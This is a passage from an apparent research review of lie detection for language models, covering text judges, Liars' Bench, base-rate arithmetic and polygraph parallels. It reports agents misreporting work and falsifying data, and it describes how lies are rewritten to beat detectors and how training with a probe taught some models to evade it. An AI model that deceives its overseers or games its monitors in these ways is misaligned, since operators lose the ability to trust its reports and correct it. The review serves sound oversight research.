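| EleutherAI's judge | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

On Iris, the organisers' judge ranked replies nearly as well as EleutherAI's method, so EleutherAI considers that dataset too easy. Notus is more informative because the organisers' judge did little better than chance there. The team kept adjusting its method to these datasets for a month, so it would probably score lower on new data. Its balanced accuracy averaged 83% over both datasets, which is higher than the 74% average for classifiers of human statements. The two figures aren't comparable, though, because many of the example lies contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that Somalia is a type of pasta, whereas a stranger's alibi can't be checked against common knowledge.

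EleutherAI also found that a judge can use its own knowledge to guess what the suspect knows. The team selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it had got wrong every time. They paired every question with the same apology for not knowing the answer, which was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judges told the two groups apart with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76. The small Qwen judge's own ability to answer the question was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.82. Models train on much of the same text, so they tend to know the same things.

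Fact-checking is useful only where the judge's knowledge overlaps with the suspect's. A judge can't tell from general knowledge whether an agent ran the tests this afternoon. EleutherAI expects fact-checking to become less effective as models grow more capable, since a weak judge may lack knowledge that a stronger suspect has. A judge that treats every confident false claim as deceptive will also flag honest mistakes. Such mistakes may be rare in a competition that labels statements by what the model consistently believes, but deployed models make them often.

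Judges that do respond to wording may rely on the wrong cues. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found that language models judging human statements relied too much on specific details as a sign of truth and often linked "uh" and "um" to lying. A model's written report would not normally contain "um", and an invented test result can be as specific as a real one. In the Werewolf games, where outside knowledge is of little use, five language models identified the speaker's side from single statements with 61% to 70% accuracy. That is better than chance, but the speaker's side is easier to establish than whether a statement is a lie, and differences in what the two sides know may have helped the models.

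### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on a wider range of lies than false statements of fact. The benchmark labels a statement as a lie if it contradicts a belief that the model consistently states or shows when nothing pushes it to lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes four of the benchmark's datasets. The last column of the table is an assessment of what a reader could use.

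| Dataset | What the model says | Why this counts as a lie | Evidence in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Something false about itself, for instance that it is human | It believes otherwise and has instructions to convince the user | The instructions, if the monitor sees them |
| Gender Secret | That it doesn't know the user's gender | Its other answers depend on the gender it learned in training | Almost none |
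| Harm-Pressure Choice | A wrong answer to a question about biological or computer security | It gave the right answer in harmless contexts | The error, and the user's harmful purpose |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | That it doesn't know how to do something dangerous | It showed the knowledge elsewhere | The harmful context, and what similar models know |

Gender Secret is the clearest case of a lie that a monitor cannot detect from text alone. An honest model with no information about the user would give the same reply, perhaps in the same words. Reading the reply more carefully would not help, because it is a lie only in light of the model's training and its other conversations. EleutherAI's method of asking what the judge itself knows also fails, since an ordinary judge never learned the secret.

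At the other extreme, some of the benchmark's lies include a statement by the model that it is lying. EleutherAI quotes a reply in which the model correctly places Ankara in Turkey, says that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places the city in Luxembourg. This is a lie under a definition based on belief alone, but it would deceive nobody, so catching it is very little evidence that a judge can detect deception.

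The detectors tested in Liars' Bench did well in some settings and failed in others. According to Moustafa and colleagues, they failed especially where the transcript alone does not show the lie. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy near chance in many settings for two common types of detector: activation probes, and classifiers that read a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions. The competition modelled its validation data on Liars' Bench, so the low score of the organisers' judge on Notus suggests that text-only judges have similar trouble.

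Some of the failures may be due to the data. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual safety refusals to check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's replies in Harm-Pressure Choice. It disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. A label can still be right when the key is wrong, because a model that abandons a mistaken belief under pressure is still stating something it doesn't believe. But a judge that checks facts would be marked wrong for classifying that true statement as honest. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects published results.

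*Beyond Liars' Bench* tests whether more varied training lies would help. Moustafa and colleagues studied activation probes rather than text monitors, but their result bears on any trained detector. They added fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to the training data, then tested the probes on the four datasets in the table. A simple probe on a deeper layer of a Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.84 on Convincing Game, 0.56 on Gender Secret, 0.31 on Harm-Pressure Choice and 0.13 on Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report. A score of 0.13 means that the probe scored the lie lower than the honest statement in 87% of pairs, so the signal had changed direction, as the pronoun cue did in human statements.

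Training on all three types of lies together never gave the best result on any dataset. But when Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 at the same layer. So the lies are easy to tell from the honest statements within each dataset. As with the fake hotel reviews, it is unclear whether the probe detects lying or something else that differs between the two groups.

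### What written reasoning adds

A judge that can also read the model's reasoning may find the missing evidence there. Cooney and colleagues trained their own version of the gender-secret model. When a user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny this, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The reply alone is no different from an honest one, but the reasoning shows that it is a lie.

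Their results on instructed lies suggest how much difference written reasoning makes. GPT-5.5 Pro judged answers to trivia questions from 32 models, without seeing the instructions to lie. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.99 for 27 of the 28 models that can reason in writing before they answer. For the four that cannot, Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, it was between 0.52 and 0.60. Lower capability probably doesn't explain the gap, although those four are among the least capable models in the set. Qwen3-4B has the same score as Llama 3.3 70B on a general index of ability but writes out its reasoning, and the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on its answers, compared with 0.53 on Llama's.

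The two judges had to decide different things, which probably explains why the more capable one did badly on trivia while EleutherAI's small one did well on similar questions. Under EleutherAI's prompt, a confident false claim counts as deceptive. Cooney and colleagues wanted their judge to be nearly certain that the model was lying, and a wrong answer given without reasoning could just as well be a mistake.

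All of this depends on the model writing down what it knows or plans. Cooney and colleagues taught their trained models to reason openly about the secret and discarded runs in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They acknowledge that this favours a judge that reads reasoning, and it partly explains why the judge still scored 0.82 on those models. They also did not tell any model to keep its intentions out of its reasoning. If a coding agent writes only "now write the summary" in its reasoning before it claims that the tests passed, the reasoning gives the judge no extra evidence.

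The operator also has to be able to read the reasoning. Morales and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, OpenAI's API showed customers how many reasoning tokens a model had used but not the raw reasoning. They suggest using the token count as a signal when the reasoning is hidden. However, they compared only averages over many runs and have not yet tested whether the length of the reasoning can identify a single lie.

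## What a flag is worth when lies are rare

Researchers usually test lie detectors on roughly equal numbers of lies and honest statements. But most of what a language model writes in ordinary use is probably honest, so a monitor has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a lie. As a result, a detector that does fairly well in tests can still be wrong nearly every time it flags a statement.

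### Working out the positive predictive value

To calculate the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged statements that really are lies, count the two kinds of flag. If a share *b* of all statements are lies, the monitor correctly flags *b* × TPR of the total, where TPR is the true positive rate. It wrongly flags (1 − *b*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives Bayes' rule:

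PPV = (*b* × TPR) / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR).

Suppose a model makes 100,000 statements and 1% of them are lies. Suppose also that a detector correctly classifies 74.4% of lies and 74.4% of honest statements, the average for published classifiers of human statements. It catches 744 of the 1,000 lies, but also flags 25.6% of the 99,000 honest statements, or 25,344. Of the 26,088 flagged statements, 744 are lies, so the PPV is 2.9%. If half of the statements were lies, the same detector's PPV would be 74.4%.

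The operator can raise the threshold until only 1% of honest statements trigger a flag. To estimate how many lies the detector would still catch, assume that the scores of lies and honest statements follow bell curves of equal width. An accuracy of 74.4% on both then puts the averages 1.31 standard deviations apart. The top 1% of honest statements starts 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average, which is 1.02 above the average for lies, so only 15.5% of lies score that high. The detector now catches about 155 lies and raises 990 false alarms.

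Better detectors exist. The table below includes one with a true positive rate of 73.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, and the section on activation probes explains where those figures come from.

| Detector | Share of lies | Lies caught | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.4% accurate on both classes | 1% | 744 | 25,344 | 2.9% |
| Same detector, 1% false positive rate | 1% | 155 | 990 | 13.5% |
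| 73.2% of lies caught, 1% false positive rate | 1% | 732 | 990 | 42.5% |
| 73.2% of lies caught, 1% false positive rate | 0.1% | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |

If 1% of statements are lies, a detector that catches every lie but also flags 1% of honest statements will be right in only about half of its flags (a PPV of about 50%). Once a detector catches most lies, it can improve mainly by lowering its false positive rate.

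The same calculation is quicker with odds, because a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by TPR / FPR. For the first detector this ratio is 2.9, so odds of 1 to 99 become 2.9 to 99. For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio has to be 99 when 1% of statements are lies, and 999 when 0.1% are.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on 400 honest statements, about as many as the English part of DEFABEL contains, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.75%. Showing that a rate is near 0.1% takes many thousands of honest statements, preferably from the setting where the monitor will run.

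### How often deployed models lie

Nobody knows the base rate of lies in deployed models, but OpenAI has published some related figures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used an automated grader to label replies from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They compared the results with those for the earlier GPT-5.2. The table gives the number of labels per 100,000 replies.

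| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Presents information as true although its reasoning indicates that it is not | 268 | 322 |
| Claims to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256 | 259 |
| Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 247 |
| Misstates the output of a tool or invents a result | 65 | 207 |

A reply can have several labels, so the share of GPT-5.4's replies that showed at least one of these behaviours is between 0.3% and 1.0%, depending on how much the labels overlap. Only the first definition requires evidence that the model believed its statement was false, so the rate of lies in the strict sense may be closer to 0.3%.

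The grader is also detecting something rare, so even a small false positive rate can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose, using invented error rates, that it correctly labels 90% of the replies that fit the first definition and wrongly labels 0.2% of the others. The true rate would then be about 136 per 100,000, not 322, and most of the labels would be wrong. The estimate could also be too low, because the grader has no evidence of a lie that the model's reasoning doesn't reveal. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses in open-ended real traffic.

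Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and traffic from the coding agent Codex, so their figures are weak evidence about agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 agent coding tasks based on the company's internal traffic. A monitor flagged 0.063% of tasks for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and 13.62% for minor misbehaviour, which often means overstating confidence or success. Many of these flags concern actions rather than statements, but an operator who wants to catch every exaggerated success report may still face a much higher base rate than one looking only for serious deception.

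The base rate also depends on the task and the model, so a PPV measured on one model or kind of work can't be assumed to hold for another. In one simulated research task in the same system card, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. In the file-review jobs that Smyth and colleagues designed, agents falsely claimed a complete review in about 36% of all runs. If those claims were all lies, a flag from the 74.4% detector would be right about 62% of the time.

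### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

The communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine described in 2001 how the mix of lies and truths affects accuracy. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, summarises their model as

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies).

Bond and DePaulo reported that judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If those rates stay fixed, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 54% when half of the statements are lies, and 60.9% when only 1% are. In the second case, though, the judges' disbelief would be worth almost nothing, because the chance that a statement they call a lie is one (the PPV) falls from 55% to 1.2%.

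A suspicious judge, by contrast, becomes less accurate as honest statements become more common. This could explain the 15.9% accuracy that Markowitz and Levine found for an AI judge, assuming most of the interviewees were honest.

Experiments support the model for human judges. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy changed linearly with the base rate in all three, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

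Levine's *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data, starting from truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. It examines truth bias, the resulting gap between accuracy on truths and on lies, and the effects of making half the statements lies, as nearly all studies do. By the Park-Levine formula, the 54% accuracy figure depends on that proportion of lies as well as on the people judging.

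Some deception researchers dispute the model. According to *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to a 2015 critique by Burgoon, the rival interpersonal deception theory holds that people do respond to whether a speaker is lying, and the two sides disagree about how much interaction changes the effect of base rates. The dispute is about people, whose judgments may shift during a conversation. A monitor that scores each statement separately at a fixed threshold follows the formula exactly, as long as the kinds of lies and honest statements stay the same.

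### The polygraph as a precedent

The same arithmetic applied when the United States government screened employees for spies with polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked out what would happen if 10,000 employees took the test and 10 of them were spies. It assumed an accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.90. That is higher than the council expected from polygraphs in practice, and higher than the 0.82 that the bell-curve assumption gives for the 74.4% text detector.

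| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| PPV | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the second threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. When the National Research Council applied the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed were guilty. The council concluded that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per correct detection far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does.

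The table also shows that passing at the second threshold lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%. The council worried that agencies treated a pass as clearance, and judged that a spy like the FBI's Robert Hanssen could have passed such tests repeatedly during 15 years of spying. An unflagged report from a language model deserves the same caution, because with the 74.4% detector set to a 1% false positive rate, 0.85% of unflagged statements are still lies, compared with 1% of all statements.

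The council advised agencies that, if they used the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Similarly, OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that when its monitoring flags an agent, the agent's actions need review, but the flag doesn't establish that the agent acted against its instructions.

### Adding a second check

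Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one for patients who test positive. The council noted that no such follow-up test existed for the polygraph. Operators of AI agents are better placed because they can compare an agent's claim that it ran software tests with the execution log.

Suppose the 74.4% detector sends its 26,088 flagged statements to a log check that confirms 95% of the lies and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest statements. That leaves 707 lies and 253 false alarms, for a PPV of about 74%. The 256 lies that the first stage missed never reach the check. If the first stage uses the stricter threshold, the log check handles only 1,145 statements and the final PPV is about 94%, but the system catches only 147 of the 1,000 lies.

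The gain depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the second stage is another language model that reads the same text and mistakes the same honest but evasive wording for lying, it will confirm the false alarms and the PPV will stay near 2.9%. The second stage should therefore have new evidence and shouldn't see the first stage's score. Similarly, the National Research Council says that polygraph examiners would agree more often if they saw earlier verdicts but would probably become less accurate as a group.

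OpenAI uses several stages in its internal monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Stages that take little compute can come first because later stages only have to examine the cases that remain.

Another way to raise the PPV is to look where lies are more common. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes finding misbehaviour from how users respond to a model. If conversations with dissatisfied users contained lies twice as often, 2% instead of 1%, the 74.4% detector's PPV would rise from 2.9% to 5.6% in those conversations. The operator would still miss lies that users don't notice, which may be the more harmful ones.

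### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

A monitor with a low PPV can still be useful. If investigating a flag costs *c* and catching a lie saves *s*, an investigation is worthwhile whenever the probability of a lie is greater than *c*/*s*. The table compares three policies for the 100,000 statements, assuming that an investigation costs $5 and always determines whether a statement is a lie.

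| Policy | Investigations | Lies caught | Net benefit if a caught lie saves $500 | Net benefit if it saves $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate everything | 100,000 | 1,000 | $0 | −$450,000 |
| Detector 74.4% accurate on both classes | 26,088 | 744 | $241,560 | −$93,240 |
| Same detector, 1% false positive rate | 1,145 | 155 | $71,775 | $2,025 |

When a caught lie saves $500, the threshold with a PPV of 2.9% is much better than the one with 13.5%, and is the best possible threshold for this detector. At that saving, investigating a statement is worth the money if the probability that it is a lie is above 1%. The threshold is halfway between the average scores of lies and honest statements. A score there is equally common among both, so a statement with that score has exactly the base-rate probability of being a lie, 1%. When a caught lie saves only $50, the same threshold wastes a lot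 of money.

An operator can therefore set different thresholds for different claims and responses. A false report that a backup exists could do far more harm than a false report that the agent proofread a memo. Opening a log takes little effort, but stopping an agent in the middle of a job may be disruptive, so stopping it should require a higher probability that the claim is a lie.

The harm from a false flag is often hard to state in dollars. The National Research Council advised against basing polygraph policy on a numerical cost-benefit analysis, partly because there is no common scale for comparing an innocent person's career with a small chance of catching a spy. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some officers were effectively suspended for years. Flagging an honest language model does less harm of this kind, but it can still delay the people who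 rely on its work.

### Pooling many statements

An operator may care more about whether an agent lies habitually than about any single statement. Several weak signals can then combine into stronger evidence. Suppose 1% of agents lie in every report and the rest never do. The operator averages the 74.4% detector's scores over each agent's reports and sets the threshold so that it flags 0.1% of honest agents.

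If the errors in different reports are independent, averaging *n* scores shrinks their random spread by a factor of √*n*, so with 10 reports the gap between honest and lying agents grows from 1.31 to 4.15 standard deviations. But a detector may also react to an agent's persistent style, such as a habit of hedging. That error is the same in every report, so averaging doesn't remove it. The table shows the share of lying agents caught, followed by the PPV.

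| Reports averaged | Errors independent | Half of the variation due to style | All of the variation due to style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4%; PPV 28% | 4%; PPV 28% | 4%; PPV 28% |
| 10 | 85%; PPV 90% | 9%; PPV 48% | 4%; PPV 28% |
| 100 | Nearly 100%; PPV 91% | 11%; PPV 52% | 4%; PPV 28% |

If the detector's errors are independent across reports, combining 10 reports turns a poor detector into a good one. If half of the variation comes from style, the detector catches only 11% of the lying agents even with 100 reports. If all of it comes from style, reading more reports doesn't help.

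According to Levine's account of demeanour, an honest person with a shifty manner would seem shifty in every interview. Copies of the same language model may be even more alike in style than one person is across interviews, so reports from 1,000 copies could all trigger the same false alarm.

One remedy is to compare an agent's reports with statements the same model is known to have made honestly on similar tasks. Subtracting the model's usual score on those statements removes the error due to its style, if that style doesn't change with the task. This requires reliable labels for the honest statements.

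Pooling also works less well when a dishonest agent lies only occasionally. If one in ten of its reports is a lie, the average score shifts by a tenth as much as it would if every report were a lie. Even with independent errors, the monitor would then need about 1,000 reports to match the result it would get from 10 reports that were all lies. A flag would mean that the agent probably lies sometimes, but the operator would still have to find out which reports were false.

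## What happens when the liar adapts to the detector

The calculations in the previous section treat a detector's error rates as fixed. A liar may be able to change them by studying how the detector works or by having a language model rewrite the statement. A model can also adapt without knowing anything about the detector if its training rewards undetected lies.

### Coaching people to sound truthful

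Psychologists have tested coaching on Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a checklist for rating testimony. *Verbal Lie Detection* explains that all 19 criteria count as signs of truthfulness, so liars can raise their scores by adding them, with no risk of lowering them. In *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (2000), 45 people described a filmed event. One group had watched the film. The other two had only an outline and pretended to have watched it, and one of these had learned about the criteria. The informed liars scored about as high as the truth-tellers and higher than the uninformed liars. A British expert in the method judged most of the informed liars truthful.

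That experiment compared coached liars with uncoached truth-tellers, but honest people can learn the criteria too. In *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues coached both liars and truth-tellers. Their 180 participants, aged six and up, either played a board game while someone came in and wiped a blackboard, or pretended that this had happened. Everyone was told to give plenty of detail. About half were also coached for a few minutes on specific criteria, such as quoting what people said and admitting to gaps in memory.

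With only basic advice, truth-tellers averaged 6.50 points out of 15 and liars 5.80. With extra coaching, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that coaching narrowed the gap, because the two gaps didn't differ significantly from each other. Coaching more clearly raised scores overall, except among six- to eight-year-olds. The published averages imply about 6.6 for coached liars and 7.0 for coached truth-tellers. A threshold set using uncoached people would therefore pass many coached liars, even if honest people still scored slightly higher.

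Raters also scored the statements on Reality Monitoring criteria, which the coaching didn't teach but which overlap with the ones it did. The gap between truthful and deceptive statements on these criteria shrank from about 1.5 standard deviations to 0.7. Keeping a cue secret may therefore give limited protection if it resembles one that liars know about.

Some cues work only because liars have the wrong idea of what sounds honest. Maier, Niehaus and colleagues (2018), in *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers*, tested a model in which liars try to imitate the detail of real memories but, for strategic reasons, avoid certain other criteria that raters use as signs of honesty. For example, once liars learn that raters treat an admitted memory lapse as a sign of honesty, they have no reason to avoid admitting one.

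### When telling everyone improves detection

Checkable details differ from other cues because a liar who invents one risks exposure. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *The verifiability approach*, collected alibis from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who were innocent. They told half the participants beforehand that someone would look at whether their details could be checked. The warning led truth-tellers to add checkable details but did not have that effect on liars, so it made the lies easier to detect.

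Harvey, Vrij and colleagues (2017), in *Applying the verifiability approach to insurance claims settings*, found a similar benefit with 40 genuine and 40 fabricated claims. Warning the claimants raised accuracy from about chance to about 80%. Only half of them got the warning, so the 80% is based on few statements, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) independently repeated the warned half of the mock-crime experiment with 72 people and found a smaller difference. Truth-tellers gave an average of 7.2 checkable details and liars 3.8, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 1.14 in the original. Because everyone got the warning, the replication supports the cue but doesn't test whether warning people helps. Separating checkable details from the rest may also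 be unnecessary, since in both experiments the total number of details distinguished liars from truth-tellers better than the number of checkable ones.

Two meta-analyses found average differences in checkable details that were above zero but smaller than those two results. Palena, Caso and colleagues, in *The Verifiability Approach*, found an effect size of 0.42 across 20 comparisons, which depended on whether the interviewees had received the warning. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* reports 0.49 across 28. A cue of that size gives about 60% accuracy by itself, so even a cue that survives disclosure can be weak.

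### Cheap and costly cues

Once liars know which cues help them, they can fake some with little effort or risk, such as quoted speech, vivid description and a modest "I may be wrong about the time". Other cues are risky to fake because producing them exposes a liar to a loss that an honest person doesn't face. Naming a witness whom the investigator will call is one example.

Giving checkable details is risky for a liar only if someone might check them. Suppose that inventing a receipt number gains a false claimant $100 on average by making the insurer more likely to pay, and that exposure would cost $1,000. Inventing the number is then profitable whenever the chance of a check is below 10%. An honest claimant with a real receipt loses nothing however often the insurer checks. Liars may therefore be more willing to supply checkable details when they doubt that anyone will check. In the replication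 by Verschuere and colleagues, only 46% of participants thought it likely that the interviewer would check.

*Using the verifiability of details as a test of deception* (2016) outlines software that would score checkable details by matching word lists or recognising names. This would save human coders a lot of work, but if nobody checks the names, a liar can score well by making some up.

A coding agent can write "212 tests passed in 8.4 seconds" as easily as "the tests passed", whether or not it ran them. The extra numbers are useful evidence only if the operator compares them with the log. This check catches false numbers, but it may not deter the model from writing them unless the model responds to the prospect of a check or training penalises it for mismatches.

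### Lies that a language model has rewritten

Liars no longer have to learn the cues themselves, because a language model can rewrite their statements for them. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used 243 true stories about personal events and 262 that other people had invented from short summaries of real events. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and, in a second study, GPT-4o rewrote the invented stories to make them seem truthful, while the true stories stayed unchanged.

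The judges were a simple classifier based on word counts, a fine-tuned language model, and people who rated how detailed each story was. The table shows the two classifiers' accuracy and how much more detailed people rated the true stories than the false ones, in standard deviations.

| Judge | Original lies | Rewritten to convince people, first study | Rewritten to convince people, second study | Rewritten to convince the word-count classifier |
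|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 64% | 64% to 65% | 63% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 78% | 71% to 77% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Readers rating detail | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.36 |

Rewriting a story worked when it was tailored to the judge. The word-count classifier's accuracy fell to chance on stories aimed at it, while human readers did as well on those stories as on the originals. Stories aimed at the readers had the opposite effect. These results are thin evidence that a monitor is safe as long as nobody knows how it works. The accuracies of 63% to 77% come from rewriting aimed at people, and nobody aimed a rewrite at the fine-tuned model, so its high scores don't show that it would withstand one.

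The rewriting also left a new trace, a difference in length. In the version that defeated the word-count classifier, the lies averaged 215 words and the true stories 358. By the bell-curve formula in the first section, a rule based only on length would classify roughly 68% of these stories correctly, a higher share than the classifier got right on the originals. The liar could remove this trace too by asking for a longer text, and length would also become useless as a clue if honest people had their stories rewritten.

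Pfründer and colleagues gave the attacker more chances, with up to ten attempts and feedback after each. People and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B tried to change a classifier's verdict on similar stories. The classifier was a fine-tuned language model that was 78% accurate. After exclusions, 501 sequences of attempts remained, 223 by people and 278 by Llama. Llama got the classifier to judge 90.6% of lies as true, compared with 52.7% for people.

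But when the task was to make a true story read as a lie, people succeeded 52.2% of the time and the model only 4.2%. People changed the cues as theory predicts. For example, they used fewer words about thinking to make a lie seem true and more to make a truth seem false. Whatever its goal, the model added sensory and contextual detail, used fewer words about thinking and wrote more complex sentences, all of which made the text look truthful.

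### How much of this is regression to the mean?

Pfründer and colleagues used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Otherwise, a tiny change to a borderline story could have counted as a success. But choosing extreme scores leads to regression to the mean. A classifier's score depends partly on accidents of wording, and the lies with the highest scores will tend to be those whose accidental wording made them look especially deceptive. Almost any rewording replaces some of these accidents, so the scores will move back towards the average even if the writer isn't trying to fool anyone.

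To measure the effect of rewording alone, the team had the same model paraphrase the stories once, with no mention of deception. This led the classifier to classify 35.4% of the lies as true. When the model was told to fool the classifier, its first attempt succeeded with 53.8%, so the instruction to deceive added about 18 percentage points. The 90.6% figure is higher mainly because the model could keep trying.

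Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain all of the 35.4% either. The researchers selected the true stories in the same way, yet after plain paraphrase the classifier labeled only 0.8% of them as lies. On average, its confidence in its original verdict fell by 32 points for lies and by one point for truths. More likely, this classifier tends to label the model's ordinary prose as truthful.

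The classifier's AUROC was 0.86 on the full set of test stories and 0.77 after the model's attempts, but comparing these figures understates the damage. The second figure covers only selected stories, all of which the classifier had initially labelled correctly, so its AUROC on them must have started at 1. It may also have stayed as high as 0.77 partly because each sequence of attempts ended as soon as the verdict changed, which left many lies just past the threshold. A stricter threshold would catch some of these lies but cause more false alarms, and an attacker who kept going might push the scores further.

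The classifier may also have been unusually easy to fool. It was only 51% to 59% accurate on four other collections of lies, so it probably relied heavily on features specific to these stories. The rewriting may have removed those features rather than general signs of lying.

### Text that a model wrote from the start

An agent's false report doesn't start as a human draft whose cues must be removed. If a classifier trained on human statements classifies a model's normal prose as truthful, it will probably pass nearly all of the agent's reports, whether honest or dishonest. The operator would see few false alarms and might conclude that the monitor works.

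Neither rewriting experiment tested this directly. The model was editing stories that people had invented, not making claims about its own work. The results are a good reason to distrust a monitor trained on human lies, but they don't show that a model's own lies are undetectable. A classifier trained on honest and dishonest statements from the same model wouldn't mistake the model's style for honesty, because both groups would share that style. It would still need some other difference to tell them apart.

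When one model summarises another's work, the paraphrasing may remove whatever cues the original report had, even if nobody intended to hide anything. Pfründer and colleagues raise the same concern about retelling and translation. A monitor should therefore read the agent's original message rather than a summary.

During training, a model may get something very similar to a lie detector's score after every message and a chance to try again, which it doesn't get in ordinary use.

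### Training a model with a lie detector

Developers often train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer a pleasing falsehood if they don't notice it is false. A lie detector could alert them, but the model might then learn to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, investigated when training with a detector makes models honest and when it teaches them to evade the detector.

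The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each contains background facts, a question, and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is no. The researchers trained an activation probe on 5% of the data and used its verdicts to simulate human ratings of the rest. A lie the probe missed scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a lie it caught −1.

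The probe used the original model's activations as that model read an answer, not the activations of the model in training. The model in training could therefore get past the probe only by changing what it wrote, which makes the experiment more relevant to text-based monitors than its use of a probe suggests.

With these rewards, lying at random is a bad strategy against even a mediocre detector. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average lie earns

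2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*,

which is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever *t* is above one third. At a true positive rate of 57%, the average lie earns only 0.29 points. A model that still lies most of the time must have found lies that the detector tends to miss.

Some models did exactly that. The table gives outcomes from the paper and from *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

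| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Penalty for departing from the starting model | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | Standard | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | Standard | 93% |
| GRPO | About 68% | Strong | About 25% |
| GRPO | About 68% | Weak | Up to 95% |
| DPO | 82% | Standard | 15% |

In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score better than the others, so the model can learn by trial and error which lies the detector misses. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and never tries out its own. Models trained with DPO lied about half as often on average as those trained with GRPO, and never in more than 65% of answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the DPO models mostly learned how often the simulated raters preferred lies, and may have been largely unable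 to tailor their answers to the detector.

A detector with a high true positive rate helps because the training data then contain few examples of successful lies. The penalty, KL regularization, discourages the model from drifting from its starting point, which here was a fairly honest chat model. Developers normally use it to keep the text fluent. In this experiment it also seems to have kept some models honest when the detector alone was too weak to do so.

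Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies. Their probe caught about 91% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%, on conversations much like its training data. A typical text classifier would struggle to meet that standard. If the 74.4% detector from the previous section were set to catch 90% of lies, then under the same bell-curve assumption it would also flag about 49% of honest statements. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would catch only 15.5% of lies, and by the formula above even random lying would then be rewarded more than honesty.

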